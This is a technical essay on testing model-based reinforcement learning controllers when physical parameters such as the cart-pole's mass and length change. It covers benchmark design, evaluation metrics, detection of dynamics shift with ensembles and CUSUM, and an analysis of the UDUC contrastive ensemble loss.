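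Gym's code sets the pole's half-length to 0.5, which makes the pole 1.0 long. The default in the Real-World RL suite is 1.0, so the two numbers probably describe the same pole. Zhang and colleagues take their cart-pole from Gym but start from l = 1.0. If they put that number into Gym's equations unchanged, their nominal pole is twice as long as Gym's and moves √2 times more slowly. A "length 0.75" in one paper can therefore differ from a "length 0.75" in another by a factor of two.

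The ambiguity also affects how hard the test is. Zhang and colleagues' episodes last 100 steps, which is two seconds at Gym's time step. With no control, a pole released at rest at 1° takes about 100 steps to reach 12° if l = 3 is the half-length, and about 70 if it is the full length. Either way, a controller that does nothing collects most of the available points at the long end of the range. In episodes this short, a curve that stays high for long poles may reflect their slow fall more than the quality of the controller.

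### One constant at a time, or several

A sweep changes one constant and leaves the others at their defaults, so it shows which constant reduces performance when changed. *Contextualize Me* includes such sweeps on the cart-pole and other small tasks, with an agent trained on the default setting and tested at 22 magnitudes of each constant, from 0.1 to 2.2. These tests use the software library that *CARL* (2021) introduced. It lets researchers set the physical parameters of common tasks and decide whether the agent can see them.

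A test can also change several constants at once. For the cart-pole, *Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports results on a grid of lengths and push forces, averaged over 20 episodes at each point. Lee and colleagues average over combinations in which push and length both lie outside the training range, so it's impossible to tell from the average which of the two caused a loss. Zhang, Wang and Boedecker run their main tests as sweeps, then add one test with all constants away from their defaults and another in which a constant drifts at random during the episode.

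Sweeps take much less computation than a full grid. With 20 values for each of two constants, two sweeps need 40 settings and a full grid needs 400. The planner of Zhang and colleagues evaluates 500 action sequences in each of five rounds, over 15 steps and with 20 particles, so each push requires 750,000 model predictions. But sweeps can miss the worst cases, because they don't change both constants at once. A 2 N push is enough to catch the nominal pole from any starting state, and a 10 N push is enough for a pole of mass 10. When the heavy pole is combined with the weak push, the force limit derived earlier implies that the pole can't be caught from about 63% of the starting states.

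### Test points that no controller can solve

At such a point, a low score can't be used to judge the model. An oracle controller shows whether a better score was possible, because it uses the same planner as the controller under test but plans with the true equations and test parameters. If the oracle keeps the pole up for 40 steps and the learned model for 38, the motor is limiting the score. If the oracle instead reaches 200 steps, the low score comes from errors in the learned model.

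Intuition is a poor substitute for this check. According to the equations of motion, a very light and long pole falls slowly, and the motor can hold it at a larger tilt than a heavy one. It is harder to balance only in that the cart needs more room on the track. Packer and colleagues, however, suggest that such a pole would be harder to balance overall.

A policy trained with the true constants as extra inputs doesn't give a reliable upper bound on performance either, because its training can fail, whereas an oracle planner needs no policy training. In *Contextualize Me*, agents on the pendulum task received all the constants alongside the state but often failed to learn anything useful on some random seeds.

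Neither Lee and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues included an oracle among their cart-pole baselines. Zhang and colleagues did include an ensemble whose nine members all have exactly the training mass and length. This controller models the training pole perfectly, so any performance it loses on a new pole comes from the parameter shift and not from imperfect learning.

The oracle also reveals whether the planner is too weak even without a change in physics. In Lee and colleagues' cart-pole test, the plain model averaged 177 of 200 points under the physics it had trained on, so the new physics did not cause all of its later losses. Running the oracle on the nominal pole shows whether the search or the model is at fault. The planning horizon should be checked the same way on long poles. Over 15 steps, a pole with l = 3 that leans 5° moves by less than 1° if left alone. Doing nothing and correcting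 the tilt both earn the full 15 points, so even an oracle has no basis for choosing the correction. The oracle's score is a ceiling for that planner, and a better planner might exceed it.

### What the controller may change during the test

Packer and colleagues forbid updates to the trained model or policy at test time but allow memory. One of their algorithms uses a recurrent network, which carries information from step to step and can in principle infer the new physics from experience. They train it on trials of two episodes with the same constants and score only the second, so it has a full episode to adapt to each new pole. They consider this fair to policies without memory, which should do equally well in either episode.

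Lee and colleagues also compare against a method that updates its network weights by gradient steps during the test, using the most recent stretch of motion. This isn't a zero-shot test by the definition used so far. Its results belong in the same table only if the table makes clear that this controller kept learning while the others stayed fixed.

### Success rates and the geometric mean

Packer and colleagues count successes instead of adding up reward, because a change in physics can change the reward for the same behaviour. For example, a robot with a heavier torso uses more energy, so its reward drops even if it walks just as well. Success means keeping the pole upright for at least 195 of 200 steps on the cart-pole, and walking 20 metres on the half-cheetah.

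They then condense the nine pairings into three numbers. The default score is the success rate of controllers trained and tested on the default version. Interpolation is the success rate after training and testing on the random version. Extrapolation combines three pairings, default to random (DR), default to extreme (DE) and random to extreme (RE), in a geometric mean:

Extrapolation = (DR × DE × RE)^(1/3).

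If the three rates are 90%, 80% and 85%, the score is 84.9%, almost the same as the ordinary average. But if DE drops to zero, the score also drops to zero, while the ordinary average would still be 58%. With 1,000 test episodes, a single success in DE makes that rate 0.1% and raises the score from 0 to 9.1%. When DE is near zero, the score depends more on one episode than on the other two pairings together. The score also combines controllers trained on one setting with controllers trained on many, so DR and DE are more useful on their own for studying parameter shift from a single nominal physics.

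### Robust-AUC

For a sweep, Zhang, Wang and Boedecker plot the reward r against the value v of the changed constant and take the area under the curve, divided by the width of the range:

Robust-AUC = [1/(v_max − v_min)] ∫ r(v) dv.

The result is an average reward over the range. It shares its name with an area measure used for classifiers but, unlike that measure, doesn't lie between 0 and 1.

A controller might score 100 at pole masses 0.1 and 1, 60 at mass 4 and 20 at mass 10. If straight lines join these points, the areas under the three segments are 0.9 × 100 = 90, 3 × 80 = 240 and 6 × 40 = 240. Dividing their sum, 570, by the mass range of 9.9 gives a Robust-AUC of 57.6. On a logarithmic mass axis, the same four scores give 82, because the step from 0.1 to 1 takes up half the range.

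An evenly spaced grid puts most of its test values on very heavy poles. Zhang, Wang and Boedecker test 20 values per constant. If these are evenly spaced from 0.1 to 10, they are 0.52 apart, and only 0.1 and 0.62 are below 1. According to the earlier calculation, the low-force rule for the nominal pole begins to drop the pole near mass 1.2, so almost everything of interest falls between the first and fourth test values. A logarithmic grid would put many more test values in that range.

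Experimenters also choose which reward statistic to plot. Zhang, Wang and Boedecker train five policies, run each for 20 episodes at every parameter value, and plot the 10% quantile of the 100 rewards, the level below which only a tenth of the episodes fall. Suppose 85 episodes earn 1,000 points and 15 earn 100. The mean is 865, the median 1,000 and the 10% quantile 100. The low quantile suits a machine that must not fall, but it can hide the difference between a controller that fails 15% of the time and one that always fails.

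### Training runs and tuning

These studies normally use five independent training runs, and the number of runs limits the evidence more than the number of episodes does. If one of five ensembles drops the pole in all 20 of its episodes and the others never do, the success rate is 80%. The usual standard error for 100 independent episodes, 4 percentage points, doesn't apply here because episodes from the same run aren't independent. The experiment shows only that four of five training runs worked. The failed run also supplies a fifth of the episodes, which is enough to determine the 10% quantile by itself.

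Using test results to tune a controller can spoil a zero-shot test, even without retraining. Packer and colleagues choose each algorithm's settings by its success on the version of the task it trains on, and Lee and colleagues keep the model with the highest reward during training. Zhang, Wang and Boedecker strengthen their robustness term until performance on the nominal system starts to drop. None of these rules uses test results. On the cart-pole, Zhang and colleagues also use Robust-AUC over the test range to compare ensemble sizes and values of a training setting called the temperature, and they find that an intermediate temperature works best. This is a reasonable way to study the temperature, but if someone then adopts the best value and reports its Robust-AUC as a zero-shot result, they have used test results to choose the controller.

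### Predictive headroom

A benchmark can vary its physics widely and still be unable to show whether a controller benefits from knowing the parameters. Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, make this point about tests that draw new constants for each episode, and name CARL and the Real-World RL suite as sources of such tests. They propose a measure called predictive headroom, the amount by which the true parameters would improve the prediction of the next state for a predictor that already has the current state and action. With ξ for the physical parameters, it is

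headroom = E[ D_KL( f(s′|s,a; ξ) ‖ f̄(s′|s,a) ) ].

Here f̄ is the average of the transition functions over all parameter values, with each value weighted by its likelihood given the current state and action. D_KL is the extra loss from predicting with this average instead of the transition function for the true ξ. The outer average is over the states and actions in the collected data. If headroom is near zero, a context vector can barely improve on a single prediction, no matter how good the inference method is.

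Smirnov and colleagues measured headroom in three small artificial worlds, using 5,000 episodes of random actions per setting. In Wind, an agent moves on a grid, and a hidden wind may push it one extra cell after each move. In Resistance, actions fail with a hidden probability. In Attractor, one of four hidden corners pulls on a moving point. They compared headroom with two reference values, both calculated as if every parameter value were equally likely in every state. The fixed reference covers a standard set of states and actions, while the matched reference covers only those that occurred in the data.

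| World | Fixed reference | Matched reference | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 0.871 | 0.620 | 0.077 |
| Resistance | 0.062 | 0.059 | 0.055 |
| Attractor | 1.006 | 1.006 | 0.109 |

Headroom is low in Resistance, Wind and Attractor. In Resistance, the hidden parameter hardly changes the prediction anywhere. In Wind and Attractor, it changes the prediction a great deal, but most of it can be inferred from the current state. In Wind, a drifting agent ends up at the downwind wall, so its position reveals the wind, and the wall then blocks further drift. In Attractor, the point's position and velocity reveal the direction of the pull.

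Results from experiments with resets support this explanation. When Smirnov and colleagues moved the agent in Wind to a random position every 10 steps, without changing the wind, headroom rose from 0.078 to 0.411. With a reset every 2 steps, it rose to 0.723. In Attractor, a new position every 10 steps raised headroom only from 0.112 to 0.143, but also setting the velocity to zero raised it to 0.473. Much of the evidence was therefore in the velocity. The resets also changed which states occurred in the data, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

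The study trained no policies and measured no rewards, so it doesn't show that controllers gain more from context where headroom is high. Its random actions also reach different states than a trained controller would. A competent cart-pole controller keeps the pole nearly upright, and the mass of a motionless upright pole can't be inferred until the cart pushes it.

The standard cart-pole has no noise, so headroom, like the simulation lemma, does not reflect the size of a change. For 20 equally likely masses, headroom would be near its maximum of ln 20 ≈ 3.0 if the current state gave no information about the mass, however similar the masses were. The prediction error in degrees, or headroom after adding realistic sensor noise, would be more informative.

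### A test plan for pole mass and length

This test runs an MPC controller with a learned ensemble on one nominal cart-pole. The cart has mass 1. The planner may choose any force up to 10 N, because a fixed push would hide errors in the predicted strength of the response. Episodes last 500 steps, long enough for an uncontrolled long pole to fall. Pole lengths are given as half-lengths.

| Part of the test | Pole mass | Half-length | Settings |
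|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Mass sweep | 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.6, 3.2, 6.4 | 0.5 | 8 |
| Length sweep | 0.1 | 0.125, 0.25, 1, 2 | 4 |
| Corners | 0.05 or 6.4 | 0.125 or 2 | 4 |

Each value is double the one before, so the mass sweep has points on both sides of 1.2, where theory predicts trouble for a controller that uses little force. Testing the corners covers the worst combinations without running a full grid. With five independently trained ensembles and 20 episodes per ensemble at each setting, the 16 test settings take 1,600 episodes per controller, compared with 4,000 for all 40 combinations.

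Before any shifted test, the experimenter tunes the planner on the nominal pole until it keeps the pole up for at least 495 steps with both the oracle and the learned ensemble. If a setting can't be chosen on the nominal pole, the experimenter can choose it using two reserve poles that appear nowhere in the table, for example one with mass 0.15 and one with half-length 0.4. Tuning on these poles exposes the method to a little of the shift, so the experimenter has to report it. After that, the planner's settings stay fixed.

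Four other controllers then run on the same 16 settings with the same starting states:

- The oracle plans with the true mass and length and sets the ceiling.
- A planner with the exact equations of the nominal pole shows the loss from the shift alone.
- A controller that applies no force shows how many points a slow fall gives away.
- A simple rule that pushes at full force towards the side where the pole is falling shows whether the task needs a model at all.

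The main result is a plot of mean reward for each sweep, with one curve per trained ensemble and the oracle's curve above them. Each sweep also gets a single summary number, which is the ensemble's Robust-AUC on a logarithmic axis divided by the oracle's. For example, if the ensemble averages 330 points and the oracle 490, the ratio is 0.67. The corner settings are reported separately, and settings where even the oracle drops the pole are marked in the table.

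It also helps to record the error of every one-step prediction during the test, in degrees and degrees per second. If the ensemble and the planner with the exact nominal equations both let the pole fall at masses of 1.6 and above, while the oracle keeps it up, the parameter shift is the cause. If only the ensemble fails, its errors on the nominal pole are the first thing to examine.

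## Does an ordinary ensemble trained on one setting cover, or at least notice, a change in the physics?

Disagreement among ensemble members mostly doesn't rise as soon as a heavier pole replaces the original, although it is meant to. Disagreement depends on how much data the members had near the current state and action, and a heavier pole can spend a long time in states for which they had plenty.

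### Why the members agree

Each ensemble member trains on a different bootstrap sample, but all the samples come from recordings of the same pole. Where those recordings are dense, only the nominal transition function f(s′|s,a; ξ₀) fits them, so all the members converge on it. Training corrects any member that behaves like a different pole, because such a member predicts the recordings less accurately.

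In the earlier case, a pole at rest leans 5.7° to the right while the cart gets a 10 N push to the right. The angular velocity of the nominal pole changes by −0.261 rad/s in one step. Five well-trained members might predict −0.258, −0.260, −0.261, −0.262 and −0.264, which have a standard deviation of 0.002. With a pole mass of 10, the true change is +0.007, so every member is wrong by about 0.27, more than a hundred times that standard deviation.

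An identity makes the reason plain. With u(s,a) as the disagreement defined earlier, f̄ as the members' average prediction and s′ as the state that actually follows,

(1/B) Σ_b ‖ f̂_b(s,a) − s′ ‖² = u(s,a) + ‖ f̄(s,a) − s′ ‖².

The left side is the members' average squared error. A heavier pole changes s′ but not the predictions, so only the last term on the right changes. The disagreement u stays the same because its formula doesn't include s′.

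The same five predictions show how little the ensemble covers. Each is exactly right for some pole of the nominal length, and the masses of those poles range from about 0.07 to 0.13. More recordings of the nominal pole would narrow this range. The training has to change to produce members that behave like much heavier or longer poles, and Zhang and colleagues attempt this in *UDUC*.

Trajectory sampling doesn't help either. The 20 particles follow nearly the same trajectory, and a plan that will drop the heavy pole scores high on all of them.

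### When disagreement does rise

A controller with the wrong model eventually lets the pole reach states that were rare in training, and there the members' predictions do spread apart. We can estimate how early this happens for the feedback rule with k = 15, which balances the nominal pole but drops one with m = 1. With d = 5.4 and the heavier pole starting at rest at 1°, the tilt roughly doubles every second, passing 4° after about 100 steps and 12° after about 170. If the recordings contain no tilt beyond 4°, disagreement stays low for the first two seconds and starts to rise only about 70 steps before the pole reaches 12°.

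That is late, though the motor can still catch this pole. At 4°, it may be unable to catch a pole of mass 10 that is already falling.

The warning often comes even later, because thorough training data delays the rise in disagreement. A controller that learns by trial and error drops the pole many times before it succeeds, so its recordings include falls all the way to 12°. On the standard task, disagreement may therefore not rise before the episode ends.

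### A test of PETS under the Packer protocol

In an undated student project report, *Assessing Generalization in Probabilistic Ensembles for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bayerle, Panighetti and colleagues tested their own version of PETS in the default, random and extreme settings of Packer and colleagues. They tested one ensemble with probabilistic members and one with deterministic members. They used three networks and 20,000 training steps, and averaged five runs of 1,000 test episodes each. For comparison, they copied Packer and colleagues' scores for two model-free methods, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and advantage actor-critic (A2C).

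Besides the cart-pole, the tests included the pendulum and the acrobot, a two-link arm that has to swing its tip up to a set height within 80 steps. The table gives success scores in percent.

| Task and score | Probabilistic ensemble | Deterministic ensemble | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, default | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Cart-pole, interpolation | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
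| Cart-pole, extrapolation | 51.7 | 94.2 | 93.6 | 86.2 |
| Acrobot, default | 60.0 | 61.5 | 88.5 | 87.2 |
| Acrobot, interpolation | 36.6 | 30.0 | 72.9 | 72.8 |
| Acrobot, extrapolation | 17.4 | 16.5 | 66.6 | 64.9 |
| Pendulum, default | 96.3 | 95.9 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Pendulum, interpolation | 82.2 | 87.1 | 99.9 | 31.8 |
| Pendulum, extrapolation | 70.9 | 71.2 | 90.3 | 0.0 |

Bayerle and colleagues conclude that learning the dynamics gives no advantage when the physics change. The 51.7, apparently the most damaging number in their table, is weak evidence about ensembles trained on one setting. It was lowered by the random-to-extreme pairing, whose controllers had trained on random physics. The success rate for that pairing fell to zero, which made the geometric mean for that run zero too. If this happened in one of the five runs, the other four averaged about 65, and if it happened in two,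 the other three averaged 86. The report doesn't specify how many runs were affected. Bayerle and colleagues write that the network "adjusted to extreme variations" towards the end of these tests, which suggests that the model may have kept learning during them. If so, they weren't zero-shot tests.

The deterministic ensemble's 94.2 is more informative because the extrapolation score is the geometric mean of three success rates. None of them can exceed 100%, so each must average at least 84% to give a score of 94.2%. Ensembles trained on a single cart-pole therefore kept the pole up in at least 84% of episodes under extreme physics, on average.

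This is probably not coverage. The fixed push hides errors in the predicted response, and a model with the wrong mass will usually still pick the correct side.

The acrobot scores are hard to interpret for another reason. Both ensembles failed about 40% of the time on the same acrobot they had trained on. A controller that barely meets an 80-step deadline will miss it after almost any change, so the fall from about 60 to 17 reflects both a weak planner and the change in physics. The pendulum gives a cleaner comparison because the ensembles started near 96 there, and they still lost about 25 points while A2C lost 10. Like the acrobot scores, though, the pendulum scores include the controllers trained on random physics.

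These results don't test whether disagreement protects a planner, because the study's planner averages the members' outputs at each step and continues from the average. A plan therefore gets no penalty when the members disagree about it, whereas it would if each particle followed a single member.

### Comparing the prediction with what happened

To notice changed physics, a controller has to look at the last term of the identity, the gap between the predicted and the observed next state. It has everything it needs for this. At each step it has a prediction with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and 0.02 seconds later it has the measurement. For one state variable, the normalised error is

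z² = (s′ − μ)² / σ².

If the model and its σ are both right, z² averages 1. Adding log σ² to z² gives the training loss, computed here on a new transition. A high loss means that the observed transition was improbable under the model.

Suppose a pole stands near upright, the cart gets a full 10 N push left or right at every step, and sensor noise gives σ = 0.01 rad/s. The nominal model predicts that the angular velocity changes by 0.293 rad/s per step.

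| True pole mass | True change (rad/s) | Average z² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.293 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.279 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 0.240 | 29 |
| 10 | 0.086 | 430 |

At masses of 1 and 10, a single step is enough to raise the alarm. At 0.3 it isn't, because noise alone often produces a z² of 3. The remedy is to accumulate the evidence with a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, a method from industrial quality control:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z² − 2).

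On the nominal pole, S falls by 1 per step on average, so it stays near zero. With a mass of 0.3, S rises by about 0.85 per step. If the alarm goes off at S = 30, detecting the change takes about 35 steps, or 0.7 seconds, and fewer than one in a hundred nominal episodes of 500 steps trigger a false alarm. A lower threshold would detect the change sooner but cause more false alarms.

This is only as reliable as σ. If σ is too large, it hides the change, and if it is too small, it causes false alarms. The variances that networks learn can be wrong in both directions, so it is safer to measure the typical error on nominal recordings that the networks were not trained on. The controller also has to move the pole, because a motionless upright pole produces no error to detect.

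Disagreement between ensemble members helps to interpret a large prediction error. If the members disagree, the controller may only have reached an unfamiliar state, but if they agree and are all wrong, the physics have probably changed.

### How well the two alarms detect changed dynamics

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2023) introduced an alarm of this kind, called PEDM. It uses a bootstrapped ensemble of probabilistic networks, much like the one in PETS. Each member draws several candidate next states, and the score is the smallest distance between any candidate and the actual next state.

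*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared PEDM with plain ensemble disagreement. To imitate a different mass, friction or motor strength, the experiments multiplied every change of state by a constant of up to 2.5, starting a third of the way into an episode. In a gentler version, the factor grew slowly. Detection was measured by AUROC, the probability that a score from the changed system exceeds one from the unchanged system, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

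Their results for a simpler detector, the Mahalanobis distance, help explain the other two. It uses no dynamics model and measures how far the current state is from the average training state, scaled by the spread of the training data.

| Task and change | Distance from training states | Ensemble disagreement | PEDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander, sudden | 0.545 | 0.536 | 0.790 |
| Lunar lander, gradual | 0.533 | 0.526 | 0.729 |
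| Acrobot, sudden | 0.537 | 0.587 | 0.948 |
| Acrobot, gradual | 0.522 | 0.563 | 0.894 |
| Breakout, sudden | 0.835 | 0.843 | 0.727 |
| Breakout, gradual | 0.769 | 0.772 | 0.667 |

On the lander and the acrobot, disagreement did little better than guessing, while PEDM detected the same change fairly well or very well. On Breakout, a simplified video game, disagreement did better than PEDM. But distance from the training states also scored high there, so the change must have led to unfamiliar states, which disagreement is good at recognising. In all six rows, disagreement scores within 0.05 of distance, as one would expect if it measures how familiar the state is and hardly anything about the physics.

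The half-cheetah, ant and humanoid are missing from this comparison because strong scaling made their simulations numerically unstable. Mittag and colleagues report results for these three only on other faults. PEDM took an average of 12.5 steps to raise the alarm, and disagreement took 27.1, across all six tasks with three kinds of sensor fault and a stuck motor.

An alarm based on prediction errors doesn't need an ensemble. The detector that Mittag and colleagues recommend uses one small network. It scores each transition by its likelihood, corrects for the score's normal drift within an episode, and averages over the last 20 steps. A two-network version with nearly the same accuracy reached an AUROC of 0.958 on the sensor and motor faults, compared with 0.917 for PEDM.

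### Detecting a heavier pole or a heavier load

Scaling every movement only crudely imitates a mass change. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) changed the cart-pole's body mass directly. They combined PEDM with a CUSUM rule, with a target false-alarm rate of 1% of normal episodes.

| Change of mass on the cart-pole | AUROC of PEDM | Steps until the alarm |
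|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.60 | 151.3 |
| Severe | 0.90 | 2.9 |

An episode without an alarm counts as about 200 steps, so an average of 151.3 means PEDM missed the minor change in many episodes. On the reacher, a simulated arm, it missed even the severe change almost every time, with an AUROC of 0.56. A likely reason is that the added mass barely altered the arm's motion, but the published scores aren't enough to confirm this.

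Small changes are easier to find in a longer stretch of motion, because a heavy pole may pass through individually familiar states but swing with unfamiliar timing. Nasvytis and colleagues' detector, DEXTER, has no dynamics model and looks for unusual patterns in the last ten states. It found the minor mass change after 46.2 steps on average, far sooner than PEDM, but needed 50.9 steps for the severe one. In *DEEDEE*, Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025) use only two statistics, the average over an episode and its similarity to a summary of the training data. They report accuracy about 5 percentage points above strong earlier detectors with roughly a 600th of the computation.

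Short detection delays can mislead when false alarms are frequent. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, trained ensembles of five recurrent networks on 10,000 nominal episodes per task and scored them by prediction error. On the cart-pole they changed the pole's length or mass, the gravity or the wind, mildly enough that the controller kept about 80% of its reward. Their best model raised the alarm after 3.6 steps on average, but it also raised false alarms on 16% of nominal steps, or eight times a second. An alarm going off at random at that rate would take only about six steps, so most of the apparent speed comes from the false alarms. The area under the curve, which doesn't depend on the threshold, was 0.84 for these changes and 0.98 for sensor faults.

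The hardest test is whether the alarm comes in time to prevent damage. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a box and carry it to a target, then made the box 20 times heavier. The arm still delivered 82 boxes out of 100, down from 99, but in 30 episodes it dropped the box from more than ten centimetres or onto the floor. Stopping the arm early enough, on average 19 steps before the accident, would have prevented all 30 accidents.

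PEDM's AUROC for the heavy box was 0.78, hardly better than the 0.76 of a detector that only compares states. But with a threshold set on nominal data, PEDM gave a timely alarm before 43% of the accidents, compared with 10% for the state comparison. The AUROC counts every step with a heavy box as abnormal, including those before the gripper has touched it, when its weight can't affect anything.

PEDM also raised the alarm in 56% of the cases that called for no intervention. In some of these, the box really was heavier, but the arm could still handle it. Similarly, when the cart-pole's mass is 0.3, CUSUM detects the change in under a second, yet the nominal feedback rule needs only 2.5% more effort than the best one. The size of the prediction error is therefore not a measure of how much reward the controller will lose. Haider and colleagues describe such detectors as very sensitive but not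 very specific.

A system that detects a change also needs a safe fallback. Haider and colleagues let the arm stop moving, which is reasonable for an arm holding a box. If a cart stops pushing, its pole falls, so after detecting the change it still needs a controller that can balance the new pole.

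## Can training on one setting produce an ensemble that spans a region of parameters?

A controller could also prepare for a new pole in advance. If some ensemble members already behaved like heavier or longer poles, a plan would score well only if it worked for those poles too. Ordinary training on one pole removes such members, so Zhang and colleagues change the training loss. In their method, UDUC (uncertainty-driven robust control), each member still fits recordings of the single nominal system, but its loss increases when its predictions resemble those of the other members.

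### The contrastive loss

UDUC adapts contrastive learning, in which a network learns to tell a real sample from decoys. The real sample, called the positive, is the recorded next state s′. The decoys, called negatives, are next states that the other members predict for the same state and action. With B members, the program draws one next state from each of the other B − 1 bell curves and puts these in a set X together with s′. Member b then minimises

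loss_b = L_b(s′) + log Σ_{x∈X} exp(−L_b(x)/τ).

Here L_b(x) is the ordinary PETS loss, calculated as if x were the next state. The first term fits member b to the recorded data. The second term gets smaller as member b assigns lower probability to the candidates in X. Because X includes s′, the second term weakens the fit to the recorded data, but it doesn't reverse it as long as the temperature τ is at least 1.

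The temperature τ sets how much the second term matters. When τ is very large, the exponentials are all close to 1, so the term is nearly constant and training produces an ordinary ensemble. When τ is small, the term is strong, and the candidates closest to member b's own prediction dominate it.

A two-member ensemble predicting the leaning pole from earlier shows the effect. The pole's angular velocity changes by −0.261 rad/s in one step, τ = 1, and both members have a fixed standard deviation of 0.01. If member 1 correctly predicts −0.261 and the negative from member 2 is −0.251, member 1's loss is 0.31. If member 1 instead predicts −0.271, it is wrong by a full standard deviation, but its loss falls to 0.05. The same change would raise its ordinary loss by 1.

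### The training loop

Training alternates between collecting data and fitting the models. The controller acts on the nominal system and stores every transition. At regular intervals, each ensemble member trains on its own bootstrapped sample of these transitions. If the controller uses a policy, that policy then trains on rollouts simulated by the ensemble, as in MBPO. An MPC controller skips this step and plans directly with the updated members.

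If every member moved away from the latest predictions of all the others, the members would chase one another. Each member therefore has a target network, a copy whose weights follow slowly:

w̄ ← ρw + (1 − ρ)w̄, with a small ρ.

Both the negatives and the predictions that the controller uses come from these copies. Zhang and colleagues also add a prediction from member b's own copy to X, a step they call self-regularisation. Member b's predictions then move away from its own past ones as well as from those of the other members.

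### Which way the members move

We can calculate the direction of the push for a single state variable with fixed variance σ². Let μ be member b's prediction and x̄ the average of the candidates, each weighted by its share of the sum in the loss. The slope of the loss is

d loss_b / dμ = (2/σ²) [ (μ − s′) − (μ − x̄)/τ ].

An ordinary loss has only the first part, which pulls μ back to the recorded state. At τ = 1, μ cancels and the slope is (2/σ²)(x̄ − s′). A member then stops moving when the weighted average of the candidates equals s′, whether or not its own prediction is right. For τ above 1, it stops at

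μ = s′ + (s′ − x̄)/(τ − 1),

on the opposite side of the recorded state from the other candidates. For τ below 1, the loss has no minimum. It keeps falling as μ moves away, so only the length of training limits the error.

The direction of the push therefore depends on the other members' predictions. If these correspond to a slightly heavier pole, member b moves towards a lighter or shorter one, even if the next pole will be heavier. The recordings can't correct this, because they contain no information about which constant will change or in which direction.

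The formula also suggests that self-regularisation keeps members from drifting too far. In the two-member example, once member 1's copy has also reached −0.271, the copy becomes the candidate with the largest weight. The weighted average then lies below −0.261, and the slope pushes member 1 back towards the recorded state. If X did not include member 1's own copy, nothing would pull member 1 back at τ = 1. Zhang and colleagues found that self-regularisation improved robustness and attribute this to a larger set of transitions, but the limit on drift may also have helped.

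### The proposition about robust optimisation

Zhang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. Their proposition states that minimising the UDUC loss is equivalent to minimising

(1 − 1/τ) E_train[L_b] + (1/τ) ( E_f[−L_b] − max_T E_T[−L_b] ).

E_train is the average over next states of the training system, and E_f is the average over next states that the ensemble predicts. T ranges over possible test dynamics whose KL divergence from the training dynamics is at most η, which grows as the temperature falls. KL divergence, written D_KL in the headroom formula, measures how far apart two probability distributions are.

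The maximum over T looks like preparation for the worst case, but it has a minus sign in front and another inside. The largest value of −L_b is minus the smallest value of L_b, so

−max_T E_T[−L_b] = min_T E_T[L_b].

The member's weights and the test dynamics T are therefore both chosen to minimise the member's loss, whereas a worst-case problem would choose T to maximise it. Suppose the set contains two poles, and the member has a loss of 1 on the nominal pole and 30 on a heavy one. The worst-case objective would be 30, and the member could lower it only by predicting the heavy pole better. The term in the proposition is the smaller loss, 1, so the heavy pole has no influence on it.

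The other term, E_f[−L_b], makes this worse for the individual member. It falls when the member is bad at predicting the states that the ensemble produces. If some of those states represent a changed pole, failing to predict that pole lowers the member's loss. Minimisation can also push the difference in brackets below zero, whereas the argument for the regulariser is that control should work on the test system if that difference is close to zero.

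The objective in the proposition also differs slightly from the loss. The proof relies on a theorem that *Understanding Contrastive Learning via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proves for images, text and other data. In that paper's loss, the positives enter as a plain average, and only the negatives enter through the logarithm of an average. The UDUC proof uses the logarithm of an average for both, so it can swap their roles. By Jensen's inequality, the swapped expression is generally smaller than the actual loss, so the proposition minimises a lower bound on that loss.

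Without the swap, the theorem of Wu and colleagues gives a worst case over the negatives. In UDUC, each member must therefore stay away from the other members' predictions under the least favourable reweighting, which puts the most weight on the predictions closest to its own. A lower temperature permits more extreme reweighting. But reweighting can't add a prediction that no member makes, so it can't introduce the dynamics of a heavy pole either.

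Even if the signs were right, the set of test dynamics would be too small. While the members agree, the proposition's formula gives η ≈ 1/τ² for one state variable, or 1 at τ = 1. With noise of 0.01 rad/s, changing the predicted angular velocity by δ gives a KL divergence of δ²/(2 · 0.01²). In the leaning-pole example, the divergence is about 150 for a pole with l = 1.5 and about 360 for one with m = 10, and without noise it is infinite. The set can grow as the members spread apart, but at the start of training it contains neither pole.

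Any robustness has to come from the ensemble as a whole. Planning with varied members can favour actions that work on many systems, even if no member is robust by itself. Zhang and colleagues make this argument when they compare UDUC to domain randomisation, which trains a controller on many simulated systems.

### The cart-pole experiment

In the cart-pole test, Zhang and colleagues gave each of nine members the true equations of motion with a fixed noise level instead of a neural network. Each member learned only its pole mass m_b and pole length l_b, so its physics can be read directly from those two numbers. The training pole had m = 0.1 and l = 1.0. Training took 500 time steps, enough for five full episodes, with a model update every 100 steps.

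The planner was the cross-entropy method, with the 15-step horizon and 500 sequences per round mentioned earlier. It kept the best tenth of each round, and each particle switched to a random member at every step. The experiment compared four ensembles:

| Ensemble | Mass and length of the nine members |
|---|---|
| Single | All equal to the training values |
| Ordinary | Learned with the ordinary loss |
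| Uniform | Placed evenly around the training values, without learning |
| UDUC | Learned with the contrastive loss at τ = 1 |

The UDUC members covered the largest area, reaching about 8 times the training mass and twice the training length, and the UDUC ensemble had the highest Robust-AUC. The spread could help because only UDUC had members for poles that were both heavy and long, where a map of prediction errors shows that the nominal equations were most wrong.

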